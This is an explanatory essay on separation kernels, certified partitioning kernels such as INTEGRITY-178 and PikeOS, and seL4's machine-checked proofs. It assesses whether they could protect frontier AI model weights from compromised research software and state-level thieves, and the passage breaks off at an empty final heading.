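# Separation kernels and multiple-independent-levels-of-security designs as a precedent for AI hosts

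## What separation kernels do and what an AI host must protect

A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides one computer into isolated compartments, called partitions, and lets data pass between them only along paths the designer declared in advance. Computer scientist John Rushby proposed the idea in 1981. Makers of aircraft and defense equipment have used such kernels for decades, typically to run a critical program and a much less trusted one on the same processor without letting the second disturb or spy on the first.

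Companies that develop the most capable AI models have a similar problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The weights have to be unencrypted on the machines that run the model, and a lot of fast-changing research software runs on or near those machines. It is an open question whether a separation kernel could isolate the weights from that software well enough to stop spies with a state's resources.

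### Rushby's argument

Around 1980, the favored way to build a secure computer was with a security kernel, a core that held the security-critical software and checked every access against a single system-wide policy. If designers could prove the core correct, they could ignore the rest of the software when judging security. The usual policy, Bell–LaPadula, came from military practice. It gives every program and file a level, such as secret or top secret, and forbids programs to read above their own level or write below it.

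Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, showed how this goes wrong with the program that queues files for a shared printer. The program has to run at the highest security level to read everybody's files, but then it may not delete a lower-level file after printing it, because deletion counts as writing downwards. Designers got round this by making the program a "trusted process", which is allowed to break the rule. Real systems accumulated many such exemptions, including for backup programs and parts of the network software, and each exempt program had to be verified along with the kernel. They all became part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security property in question. Rushby objected to the size of this base, and also to the fact that nobody could state what a proof of the kernel and the exempt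 programs together should prove, since the formal models covered the kernel's rule but gave no test for when an exemption was safe.

The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages up to the more classified system passed freely, but a human officer had to read and approve each message going down. The Guard's builders used a kernel whose policy allowed only upward flow, so sending messages down required trusted processes that bypassed the kernel's policy. Verifying those processes took far more effort than planned.

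Rushby's remedy was to start from separate machines, with each user having a private computer and a dedicated line to a shared file server. Only the file server needs to be trusted, and it runs a single program with a definite job, so its designers can specify what it must do and check that it does. Policy moves out of the kernel and into small components like the file server.

Rushby's main illustration is an encryption device that sits between a computer and a network. A "red" side handles plaintext from the computer, a "black" side handles the network, and a cipher unit joins them. The two sides must also exchange packet headers unencrypted, so a second line, the bypass, runs around the cipher. Rushby assumed the red software was too large to verify, so it might send user data through the bypass. He therefore put a small "censor" there to check that whatever passes looks like legitimate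 protocol traffic. Security then depends on the cipher unit, the censor and the absence of any direct wire from red to black. The red side could still leak some data past the censor, but only at a rate the designer will accept.

Four separate machines and a few cables would do the job, but one processor is usually cheaper. Using one processor requires a kernel again, though with a much smaller task. The kernel must make one machine behave like several machines joined by known wires, so that no component can detect the difference. It contains no rules about secrecy levels, and the trusted components need no special privileges from it. Rushby compared it to a virtual machine monitor, now more often called a hypervisor, which is software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. A separation kernel need not give each compartment an exact copy of the hardware, but it must provide the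 declared channels. The distinction between the two has since become less clear, and the survey *Virtualizing Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2021) classes a separation kernel as a very small hypervisor with fixed virtual machines and controlled information flows.

One such kernel, built by the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British government laboratory, was already in operation on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including data. Its designers kept it that small by giving each compartment a fixed block of memory and its own devices, and by letting each compartment run until it gave up the processor voluntarily. They also banned direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor, because DMA bypassed that machine's memory protection. An AI server cannot ban DMA because its accelerators depend on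 it.

Rushby proposed checking such a kernel by cutting its declared channels and proving that the compartments are then completely isolated. A software channel is a shared object that one compartment writes and another reads, so cutting it means replacing it with two private objects, one for each side. If the proof succeeds, the declared channels were the only ones. The proof must show that every operation performed for the red compartment has the same effect, as far as red can observe, as it would on a private machine, and that it changes nothing the black compartment can observe. Further conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. Noninterference is the general property that what one compartment does cannot affect what another observes except along permitted flows.

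Randell and Rushby (2007) freely admit in *Distributed Secure Systems* that proving the small policies in the trusted components add up to the security of the whole was "left as an exercise for the reader". They also describe a British program that spent a decade trying to build an office system on these principles, combining physical separation with kernels and encryption. Its trials in 1994 failed because of wrong cryptographic keys, bad network interfaces and poor performance, and the ministries involved dropped it. Randell and Rushby blame the technology and management of the time. They invented the scheme and so have an interest in defending it, but they can point to aircraft computers of similar design that work.

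### How MILS builds a system from partitions

American interest revived in the 1990s, after the large security kernels had disappointed there too. The resulting approach was called MILS, for multiple independent levels of security. A MILS designer builds a system from small, separately assured components and relies on a separation kernel, or some other separation mechanism, to keep them apart. No standard defined what a MILS system must contain, so *MILS Architecture* (Blasum, Tverdyshev and colleagues, 2013) gives working definitions for a European research project.

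A partition is a container for programs and data to which the kernel and its supporting hardware allot memory, processor time and devices. One partition might get 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. The information-flow policy lists which partitions may send data to which others. This policy often follows from access rights alone. For example, if partition A may write to a buffer that partition B may read, data can flow from A to B. Randell and Rushby stress that the sender can change only a known port or buffer, not the rest of the receiver's memory, because otherwise no component could protect itself from the components that send it data.

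The kernel controls which partitions can communicate but does not inspect what they send. A partition with permission to fetch web pages can still download a virus from one. Inspecting content is the job of a guard, a small trusted component that checks or limits what passes from one partition or network to another. Rushby's censor is an example. Blasum and colleagues describe a gateway between "green" and "brown" programs, which handle data of different classification. Two gateway partitions filter and forward the packets, and the kernel ensures that no traffic between the two programs can bypass them.

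Hardware can also act as a guard. An IOMMU is a circuit that protects memory by limiting which parts of it a device can reach by DMA. If a device has DMA and no IOMMU restricts it, the device can bypass the separation kernel. The software that controls the device must then act as the guard, which makes it part of the trusted computing base.

MILS designers ask four properties of any component that enforces policy, under the acronym NEAT:

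- Non-bypassable: no path leads around the component.
- Evaluatable: the component is small and simple enough that a proof of its correctness is affordable.
- Always invoked: the component checks every access or message, and not only the first.
- Tamperproof: nobody can change its code or configuration without authorization.

The survey *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017) explains that separation kernels leave out the device drivers and file systems that ordinary operating systems include, so that the kernels stay small enough for formal verification. Drivers and file systems run in partitions instead, where a fault in one partition should not spread to the others. But a driver that handles secret data in plaintext can still expose it, so the driver's partition needs as much care as any other component that holds the secret.

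### The parts of an AI host

An AI host is a server with ordinary processors, an operating system, drivers and several attached accelerators, which are GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, according to the estimate used in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The weights travel from storage to the accelerators through a chain of components, not all of which need access to them in plaintext.

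| Part | Job | Sees plaintext weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Holds the encrypted weight files | No |
| Key service | Releases the decryption key to approved machines | No, but its controller can unlock any copy of the files |
| Loader | Decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerators | Yes |
| Serving or training engine | Organizes users' requests or training steps and launches work on the accelerators | Usually |
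| Operating system and accelerator driver | Manage memory and move data to the accelerators | They can, unless hardware protection shuts them out |
| Accelerators | Compute with the weights in their own memory | Yes |
| Research tooling | Notebooks, job schedulers, evaluation harnesses, debuggers | Mostly no need to |

The inference engine is awkward to protect because its data passes through both the ordinary processor and the accelerator. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a server built around NVIDIA's H100 accelerator and notes that the inference server process, which runs on the ordinary processor, handles the weights and users' text, so protecting the accelerator alone is not enough. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that weights and intermediate results also pass through accelerator memory, so protecting only the processor is not enough either.

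Chip makers' current answer is confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the rest of the host cannot read it. In the design described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the weights stay encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation, a cryptographic check of what is running on the machine. The key service then releases the key into the protected virtual machine, where the whole inference engine runs. This keeps out a prying host administrator, but NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code, side channels and physical attack among the things the design does not protect against.

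The AI company Anthropic has described a design with a smaller trusted part. A small trusted loader runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by the company's secure build server. Most of the inference server runs outside that virtual machine, where engineers can change it often without affecting the security of the system. Rushby's encryption device is similarly divided into a large component that nobody can verify and a small one that might be verifiable.

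Only some research tooling can be kept away from the model weights. An evaluation harness only has to send prompts and collect answers, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) among the activities that need direct access to the weights, along with training and inference. Some of the code that researchers most want to change from day to day therefore handles the weights.

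### The attacker

RAND defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. A system at the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), can credibly claim to withstand most top-priority attacks by the world's most capable cyber institutions. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* quantifies RAND's attacker categories. A level-four operation has about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, and states run more than 100 of these annually. A level-five operation has about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion and state infrastructure built over decades.

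Thiergart and colleagues assume the same attacker in their draft standard, which they wrote for a non-profit task force that wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. RAND had judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's report dealt only with theft of the weights, while the draft standard also covers research software and the model's inputs and outputs, and guards against sabotage as well as theft. Weights are the asset best suited to a partition. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) notes that they form a single digital artifact, whereas the know-how behind a model is scattered across code, documents and people's heads.

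Against this attacker, a designer should assume that the research tooling is already compromised. RAND expects such states to hold stocks of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, and a large, fast-changing codebase will contain some. A separation kernel addresses the threat of hostile code running next to the secret. It offers much less protection against a bribed administrator or a tampered chip, and none against the theft of a second copy kept elsewhere. RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine categories and warns that strength against one category does not make up for weakness against another.

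### Four views on how to separate

Engineers who want separation this strong disagree about what should provide it. Some would buy a commercial separation kernel that outside evaluators have certified, such as INTEGRITY-178 or PikeOS. They base their case on aircraft and military equipment, where the programs are fixed and change slowly. Others trust machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies a mathematical argument that the kernel's code meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a small general-purpose kernel. None of these kernels was designed with AI hosts in mind.

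The third view relies on the hypervisors that cloud companies use to keep customers apart on shared servers, such as Amazon Web Services' Nitro system. The view developed around rented computing in general, but AI companies have begun to adapt it, and Anthropic's loader depends on a hypervisor for isolation.

The last view is that systems at different security levels should not share machines. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) describes a long-standing military practice of placing high- and low-security systems on separate processors or networks and joining them with data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same argument to AI and would put every system with direct access to the weights on its own isolated network.

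## The case for certified partitions: INTEGRITY-178 and PikeOS

The companies that sell certified separation kernels already assume that some software on a machine is hostile. PikeOS is a kernel from the German company SYSGO. Germany's information security agency, BSI (2022), certified it on the understanding that an ordinary application may be malicious and that PikeOS must still stop it from harming the kernel or other partitions. INTEGRITY-178B, an earlier version of INTEGRITY-178 from Green Hills Software in California, passed an evaluation that required the US National Security Agency (NSA) to attack it.

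The sellers can offer an AI company years of work that it could not easily repeat. The kernels already run on military aircraft, and outside evaluators have examined the designs, rerun the tests and tried to break in. An isolation layer that an AI company wrote for itself would start without that record of use and evaluation.

Green Hills Software keeps its kernel small by running even virtualization outside it, according to its *Security-Critical Overview*. The company wants a small kernel because it is easier to verify, and its end goal is certification. A company guarding model weights cares about theft, so the case for certified partitions depends on how well the certificates measure protection against theft.

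### How a partitioned processor runs

The integrator, the engineer who combines the kernel, applications and hardware into a finished system, first gives each partition a fixed range of physical memory, and the hardware enforces the boundary. PikeOS needs a processor with at least two modes. The kernel runs in supervisor mode, which allows every instruction, and ordinary applications run in user mode, which allows a limited set. Whenever an application reads or writes memory, a circuit called the memory management unit checks the address against a table that only supervisor code can change. If the application tries to access another partition's memory, the hardware raises a fault. A partition also cannot borrow memory from another, even if most of the other's share is unused.

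Processor time works in a similar way. Under ARINC 653, the avionics industry's standard for partitioned operating systems, the integrator draws up a schedule of fixed windows, and the kernel repeats it for as long as the machine runs. Here is an invented schedule for one 100-millisecond cycle with three partitions:

| Window | Partition |
|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Flight control |
| 20–50 ms | Cockpit display |
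| 50–70 ms | Flight control |
| 70–90 ms | Maintenance log |
| 90–100 ms | None (spare) |

Flight control gets 40 milliseconds in each cycle, the display 30 and the maintenance program, which keeps the log, 20. Flight control's time is split into two windows because it must run every 50 milliseconds. If the maintenance program goes into an infinite loop at 75 milliseconds, the loop uses up only that program's own time, because a timer interrupts it at 90 and the kernel takes the processor back. Flight control then starts at 100 as usual.

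Suppose the display finishes early, at 35 milliseconds. A desktop operating system would give the remaining 15 milliseconds to another program. Under a strict ARINC 653 schedule, the processor sits idle until 50 milliseconds. The idle time keeps the schedule predictable and also protects secrets. If the log program received the display's leftover time, it could measure how much it got and work out how busy the display had been.

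Fixed windows leave the processor idle for a quarter of this cycle, counting the spare window. They also delay messages. One that arrives for the log program just after the 90-millisecond mark waits 80 milliseconds for the next window. Avionics engineers accept the idle time and the delay because they have to know the worst case in advance.

Partitions exchange data through ports that the integrator declares. ARINC 653 defines two kinds of port. A sampling port holds only the latest value, which suits data such as altitude, and a queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver collects them. Each port carries data in one direction, so if flight control has a port to the display and the display has none back, the display can read the altitude but cannot send anything to flight control.

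The NSA Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), usually called the SKPP, gives a more general rule for channels. It defines each permitted flow by what acts, what it acts on, and whether the action is a read or a write. If one operation would cause several flows, the kernel must refuse the whole operation unless the configuration permits every flow.

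The SKPP also lets an integrator set rules for individual programs inside a partition. A program's own rule, if it has one, overrides the partition's rule. For example, a partition might have permission to read a neighbor's buffers while one program inside it does not. On an AI host, such a rule could let a monitoring program read a status buffer without giving the rest of its partition that access.

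All these decisions go into a file that the SKPP calls a configuration vector. It assigns memory, devices and programs to partitions, sets the quotas of time and memory, and lists the permitted flows. The file reaches the kernel in stages:

1. The integrator writes the configuration in a form that people can read.
2. A tool converts it to binary and adds an integrity seal. The tool must also be able to convert the binary back, so that a reviewer can check what the machine will actually load.
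3. The integrator loads the kernel and the vector onto the machine, for example into flash memory.
4. At power-on, a startup program checks the integrity of the kernel's code and data, then builds the live configuration from the vector.

PikeOS has an equivalent table. The integrator sets the number of partitions and their channels when building the system, and an ordinary application cannot add to them later. PikeOS partitions also have "abilities", rights to make particular privileged requests to the kernel. A program can give the programs it starts fewer abilities than its partition has, but never more.

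A kernel may allow exceptions to the fixed configuration. The SKPP permits products in which a specially authorized program can choose or rewrite the configuration at runtime, and PikeOS has system partitions with management rights. Any such program becomes part of the trusted computing base. An integrator who leaves these programs out gets a policy short enough for a reviewer to read in full, and few AI companies could describe their present servers that briefly. If the policy doesn't permit data to flow from the weight-handling partition to the research tooling, an attacker who controls the tooling can steal the weights only through a flaw in the kernel or hardware, a covert channel, or an indirect route through a third partition.

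### Aircraft and systems that use the kernels

In 2020 Green Hills told Aviation Today that the F-35 fighter and the C-130J transport use INTEGRITY-178 for safety-critical applications. The kernel also runs the Collins Aerospace display and avionics management system on Sikorsky's S-92 helicopter. PikeOS runs the loadmaster's workstation on the Airbus A400M transport. Thales also uses it in FlytX, a cockpit suite intended for the Airbus H160M military helicopter.

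The closest of these systems to an AI host is the US Navy's Tactical Combat Training System Increment II, which is used to train pilots. Collins Aerospace chose INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, a newer multicore version of the kernel, for it. The system can run four encrypted channels at once, from unclassified to top secret, so a leak between partitions could expose classified data. Green Hills Software says the system has since met "Raise the Bar", a set of 2018 US government standards for equipment that passes data between classification levels. It also says no other real-time operating system has been part of such a certification.

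This record shows that demanding customers trust the kernels. It is better evidence that they contain accidental faults than that they resist attacks, because every flight exercises the schedule and the memory protection, but an attacker may never have tried to break out of one partition into another.

### What DO-178C asks

To show aviation authorities that airborne software does what its requirements say, developers usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that replaced DO-178B. It assigns each piece of software a level from E to A according to the harm its failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure would be catastrophic, which typically means losing the aircraft.

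Level A has 71 objectives, which cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and record-keeping. For 30 of them, someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Much of the labor goes into tracing every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. The developer must justify or remove any code that has no requirement behind it. This is useful to security engineers, even though the standard has another purpose, because unexplained code is a good place to hide a back door.

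The developer must then measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, which the standard calls structural coverage. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. Level B adds both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a decision that is true when A holds and either B or C holds. There are eight combinations of the three conditions, and four well-chosen tests are enough:

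| A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True |
| False | True | False | False |
| True | False | False | False |
| True | False | True | True |

The first two rows differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters. The first and third rows show the same for B, and the last two show it for C.

The developer of a partitioned system also needs a partitioning analysis showing that no partition can alter another's code, data or I/O, or use the processor outside its own time windows. A failure in one partition's hardware must not harm the others. The kernel must meet the level of the most critical software it hosts.

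Once the partitioning is established, changes are cheaper because an integrator can update a low-criticality program, such as a maintenance log, without verifying the flight controls again. An AI company wants much the same freedom to change its research tooling.

But DO-178C is about accidents. Its tests check whether software meets its requirements, which may not cover deliberate attack. The partitioning analysis is also mostly about interference rather than unauthorized reading. A maintenance program that reads the flight controls' memory endangers nobody on board, but a research tool that reads an AI model's weights has stolen them. Aviation regulators handle deliberate attack through other documents, chiefly DO-326A and its companions. Richard Jaenicke, then a marketing director at Green Hills, told Aviation Today that the SKPP was much more stringent than DO-326A.

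### What Common Criteria and the SKPP asked

Common Criteria is the international scheme for deciding whether a product resists attack. The vendor describes the product and its security functions in a document called a security target. A licensed laboratory examines the product against that document, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly a product is examined. EAL1 requires basic functional testing. EAL4 requires methodical design and review, and is usually the highest level that ordinary commercial products reach. From EAL5 upwards, the developer must describe the design in increasingly rigorous notation, and EAL7 requires formal verification of the design. A plus sign, or the word "augmented", means the vendor accepted some requirements beyond the stated level.

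A high assurance level does not guarantee that the product does much, since a vendor can choose modest goals and prove thoroughly that the product meets them. Governments therefore write protection profiles, which fix the goals for a whole class of product. The SKPP was the American profile for separation kernels. Because it combined requirements from EAL6 and EAL7 with new ones, it included no EAL claim, but the certificates issued under it use the label "EAL 6+".

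The SKPP required the developer to write a mathematical model of the policy on data flows and a formal specification of the kernel's interface, and to prove that the two corresponded. The detailed designs underneath could be semiformal, written in a notation with defined meanings but without a full mathematical basis, so the mathematical proof did not have to extend to the code. Evaluators had to run all of the developer's tests and then search independently for weaknesses.

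Under a separate section on covert channels, the developer had to search systematically for hidden paths between partitions, estimate how much data each could carry in the worst case, and describe how an attacker would use it. NSA evaluators then checked the analysis and tested parts of it. The NSA also had to carry out its own vulnerability analysis and penetration tests, and conclude that the kernel could resist an attacker with "high attack potential". This is the most persuasive part of the case for INTEGRITY-178, because few commercial products have had to satisfy a signals intelligence agency whose own staff attacked them.

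The SKPP also included hardware in the evaluation. The developer had to specify the processor and other components, test the security features that the kernel relied on, and look for vulnerabilities at the hardware's interfaces. For mass-produced parts from other companies, the developer wrote acceptance tests to show that each part worked as the kernel required. These steps tie the result to particular hardware, but they don't check a chip's internal circuits for mistakes or sabotage.

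NIAP, the body that runs Common Criteria in the United States, reviewed the SKPP. Its *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03* (2007) calls the profile "a very good set of requirements" for certain high-assurance applications that are themselves rigorously defined. The SKPP was not meant for general-purpose operating systems, although one could run on top of a separation kernel.

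The report also lists the assumption that, if the kernel has covert channels, every program on the machine is trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk that it will use them. An AI company that expects spies to control its research tooling cannot assume this. The SKPP's designers wanted covert channels found and measured, but they relied on the choice of software to deal with any that remained.

### The certificates

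The American certificates apply to particular kernel releases and processor cards. sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, an entry in a public database of certificates, records the first certificate and a later extension to a processor card for the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) covers a newer release of the kernel on the original card. PikeOS has two German certificates at EAL5 augmented, the second from BSI (2023).

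| Kernel and release | Date | Level | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTEGRITY-178B, IN-ICR750-0101-GH01_Rel | September 2008 | EAL6+ | CompactPCI card 944-2021-021, PowerPC 750CXe |
| INTEGRITY-178B, IN-ISP448-0100-SK_LMFWPCD2_Rel | July 2009 (extension) | EAL6+ | Joint Strike Fighter card 437140-007, PowerPC 7448 |
| INTEGRITY-178B, IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel (version 4.2) | January 2011 | EAL6+ | CompactPCI card 944-2021-021, PowerPC 750CXe |
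| PikeOS 5.1.3, build S6510 | September 2022, valid to September 2027 | EAL5+ | Listed 64-bit x86, ARMv8 and PowerPC processors |
| PikeOS 5.1.3 for NXP LS1023A/LS1043A, version 3.1.0 | September 2023, valid to September 2028 | EAL5+ | NXP LS1023A or LS1043A, with two or four ARM Cortex-A53 cores |

Both PowerPC chips in the American certificates have a single core. Green Hills now sells the multicore INTEGRITY-178 tuMP and describes it as the successor to the certified kernel, but the certificates list only INTEGRITY-178B. An AI server has dozens of cores, so the best certificate in the table covers the hardware least like what an AI company would use. The American authorities archived the 2008 certificate in July 2012, after the government withdrew the SKPP.

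The PikeOS certificate is the more useful starting point because it includes 64-bit x86, the processor family in most AI servers. sec-certs' *PikeOS Separation Kernel, Version 5.1.3* lists it as active. SYSGO reached its current assurance level fairly recently. BSI (2018) certified version 4.2.2 at EAL3 augmented, and BSI (2022) kept the next release of that line, 4.2.4, at the same level. SYSGO wrote its own security target for version 5.1.3 because no protection profile applied, but the target still covers the relevant goals of separating partitions in memory and time and controlling what passes between them.

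BSI's certification report describes the tests. SYSGO's own suite exercised nearly 100% of the code. Up to 2.2% of its tests failed on some platforms, but the evaluators confirmed that none of the failures affected the certified functions. The laboratory, atsec, reran the suite on a PowerPC board and fed the kernel manipulated configuration tables. It then tried to break in by sending hand-made messages to PikeOS's system software, bypassing the library that normally builds them, and by making kernel calls directly in the processor's own instructions. No attack succeeded, even at the "High" attack potential set by the certificate's vulnerability requirement.

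Two things weaken that result for an AI company. First, atsec itself attacked the kernel only on PowerPC. For x86 and ARM, it gave its attack code to the vendor, SYSGO, which ran it and returned the logs. This was reasonable because nearly all the tests were independent of the processor, but it means the vendor tested its own product on the architecture an AI company would most likely use. Second, a laboratory's testing program is much smaller than the kind of operation SL5 is meant to stop. Surviving the tests is good evidence that the kernel has no easy flaws, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand such an operation.

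Other countries also only partly recognize high-level certificates. Under the international recognition agreement, they accept the PikeOS certificate up to EAL2 plus the requirements for fixing flaws. European signatories to a second agreement accept it up to EAL4. An American AI company can still choose to trust the German report, but the US government has not agreed to recognize the EAL5 result.

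Germany still certifies other separation kernels. BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-04-0003* (2026) covers L4Re, from the Dresden company Kernkonzept, at EAL4+ until April 2031.

### What neither kind of assurance covers

DO-178C and Common Criteria both leave much to the integrator. The SKPP warns that a conforming kernel alone is not enough to protect national security information in a larger system. The integrator must write a configuration that suits the application, and the kernel's evaluators do not judge whether it does. For example, the kernel will let a debugger read a model's weights if the configuration gives the debugger access to the partition that handles them.

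BSI similarly assumes that the people who configure and operate PikeOS are competent and honest, that the building is physically secure, and that the integrator has approved every privileged program. It also assumes that the hardware works correctly and has no undocumented side effects that matter for security. BSI adds that PikeOS cannot guarantee the absence of side and covert channels because the hardware is imperfect, and it leaves the integrator to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These are large assumptions to make about an AI data center under attack by a state.

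The certification also covers a narrow set of software. The 2022 certificate includes the PikeOS kernel and its core system software, but excludes any driver that runs inside the kernel and the board support package, which is the code that adapts the kernel to a particular circuit board. SYSGO's *Common Criteria* likewise tells customers that the company's package of certification evidence applies to the kernel without board support.

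BSI's 2023 certificate shows how an integrator could close part of this gap. It adds a clock manager, a network driver, a driver for virtual machines and the support code for one NXP processor line. The network driver runs in an ordinary partition, so the kernel's security does not depend on it. The other three share the kernel's privileges, so a flaw in any of them could defeat the separation. The evaluators reused results from the year before, but SYSGO still needed a second certification for a small embedded processor. An AI company would need comparable work for its own server boards, and neither PikeOS certificate includes an accelerator or its driver.

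### The dispute over upkeep

A certificate also goes out of date. A researcher interviewed in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) says that certification in general shows which version and configuration the evaluators examined, not whether the product is secure today. BSI puts an end date on its own certificates because methods of attack improve, and it recommends regular reassessment, for example once a year, where a buyer needs current results.

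SYSGO and Green Hills argued about this in Aviation Today in 2020. SYSGO's spokesman, Markus Jastroch, said that to the company's knowledge nobody had maintained the SKPP certificates in the nine years since the profile's withdrawal, so any flaw found in that time remained uncorrected in the certified products. He said SYSGO kept renewing its certificates and dealt with new vulnerabilities together with BSI.

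Jaenicke conceded that this was "technically correct" about the certified version but called it irrelevant. Green Hills starts from the certified code, adds features and responds to new threats; it does not expect customers to run a kernel from 2011 unchanged. For each program that needs the highest assurance, it supplies current documents and evidence at the SKPP's level. Jaenicke also pointed out that the kernel had no published vulnerabilities.

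The Green Hills Software overview describes substantial evidence, including a formal model and proof, a covert-channel analysis, a vulnerability analysis for the customer's hardware, and an assessment of how the customer's changes affect security. Such evidence could be more useful than a public certificate because it concerns the system the customer will run. But Green Hills gives it to customers, not the public. A defense program has government specialists who can examine it. An AI company would have to hire comparable people or persuade a government to lend them, and outsiders would have to trust the vendor's claim that the new evidence was as good as the old.

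SYSGO's position also has a weakness. At the time of the exchange, the PikeOS certificate was at EAL3, far below the level that INTEGRITY-178B had reached twelve years earlier. Frequently repeating a shallow examination is not obviously better than doing one deep examination and then maintaining the system privately. Jastroch also argued that high assurance levels were not sufficient for cybersecurity, but after PikeOS earned its EAL5+ certificate two years later, SYSGO's chief executive advertised it as "one of the highest security levels achievable" for embedded operating systems.

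SYSGO was nevertheless right about public certificates, and the scheme has since moved toward its position. In 2019 the countries in the international agreement limited certificates to five years. SYSGO's *Security Certification* now describes a certificate as "only the beginning" and promises customers quarterly security bulletins. An AI company without access to Green Hills' private evidence can more easily rely on a current EAL5+ certificate with a published report than on an archived EAL6+ one.

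Neither company's method removes the delay between a patch and its evaluation. A certificate applies to an exact version, so a repaired kernel is uncertified until someone evaluates the change. An operator who learns of a serious flaw can keep running the flawed certified version or install a repair that no evaluator has seen. BSI tells users to ask the vendor for a new certification and, in the meantime, to decide whether to install the uncertified patch or protect the system another way.

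## The case for machine-checked proof: seL4

Certification evaluators examine one version of a product and can test only some of the inputs an attacker might send. A mathematical proof about the code covers every possible sequence of inputs. Supporters of proof say this matters most against a state, which has the resources to spend years searching for a case the testers missed.

Advocates of machine-checked proof mainly cite seL4, a kernel which Australian researchers created. In 2009 the team finished proving that its C code behaves as its specification requires. The program Isabelle/HOL checks every logical step of the proof. When developers change the kernel, they can run the check again, and it fails if the proof no longer fits the code. Somebody then has to repair the proof, but the operator of a patched kernel can find out whether the proof still covers it.

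### What noninterference means

The property that a separation kernel's designers most want to prove is noninterference. It can be written as an equation:

```
observe(p, run(α)) = observe(p, run(purge(α, p)))
```

Here α is any sequence of actions by the partitions on a machine, and run(α) is the state the machine ends in when it performs them from a fixed starting state. The observe function picks out the part of that state that partition p can see. The purge function deletes the actions of every partition that the information-flow policy does not permit to affect p. The machine is secure if the equation holds for every sequence and every partition.

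Suppose a machine has one public register and one private register, both starting at zero. A public program stores 3 in the public register, a private program stores 7 in the private one, and the public program then adds 1 to the public register, which ends at 4. It also ends at 4 if we delete the private program's action, so the equation holds for this sequence. But if a kernel bug clears the public register whenever someone stores an odd number in the private one, the full sequence ends with 1 in the public register while the purged sequence still ends with 4, and this difference reveals to the public program that the private number was odd.

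This version of the formula is too strict for a system with a guard. Slides from NICTA (2013), the research institute where the seL4 team then worked, show a policy that lets an Internet partition send data to a work partition only through a malware filter. The plain formula deletes everything the Internet partition did, so it would count even a properly filtered download as a leak. The intransitive form of noninterference keeps an action if later actions could have carried its effect to p along permitted paths. A download stays in the sequence if the filter acts on it afterwards, but anything that reaches the work partition without going through the filter still breaks the equation. On an AI host, the same form would let model outputs reach the research tooling only through a guard.

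Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), proved a variant called nonleakage, which compares two runs that start with different secrets instead of deleting actions from one run. Suppose two machine states match in everything visible to partition p, to the scheduler and to every partition that may send p information over the next n steps. After n steps, everything visible to p must still match. The team chose this variant because seL4 runs partitions on a fixed schedule that everyone may know, so hiding how often another partition ran would serve no purpose. If the weight-handling partition had no permitted path to the research tooling, an operator could swap in a different model's weights and, timing aside, nothing visible to the tooling would change.

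### The chain of proofs

The chain of proofs starts with an abstract specification, about 4,900 lines of logic that describe what each kernel call does. The 2009 proof shows that the C code can do only what the specification allows. The specification does not allow buffer overflows or crashes inside the kernel, so the proof rules out those errors too.

A compiler could still translate correct C into faulty machine code, so for some processors an automatic tool proves that the compiled binary behaves as the C code specifies. This removes the compiler, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, from the trusted computing base.

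A seL4 program can use memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that names the object and the permitted kinds of access. The 2011 integrity proof shows that a program can change only what its capabilities authorize. In the 2013 confidentiality proof, Murray and colleagues established nonleakage by showing that what is visible to partition p after any single step may depend only on what was visible to p before, on the scheduler, and on the running partition if that partition may send to p. Because this is true of each step, it is true of any number of steps.

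The seL4 team proved confidentiality for the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and then extended the result to the C code. But if a specification lets the kernel return "any free identifier", the C code could satisfy it and still leak another partition's secret through the identifier it chooses. The team therefore had to remove every such choice that a program could observe, which took nearly as long as the confidentiality proof.

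The work exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, seL4 destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it. A partition that deletes its own capability could therefore detect whether another partition still holds one. Keeping a spare copy of each shared capability where no partition can reach it closes this channel.

The theorem applies only after an initial program with full authority has created the partitions, handed out their capabilities and destroyed itself. From then on, Murray and colleagues assume that all software outside the kernel is malicious and colluding, and that it knows the code and configuration of the whole system. An AI company has to assume the same about its research tooling.

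### Where the proofs hold

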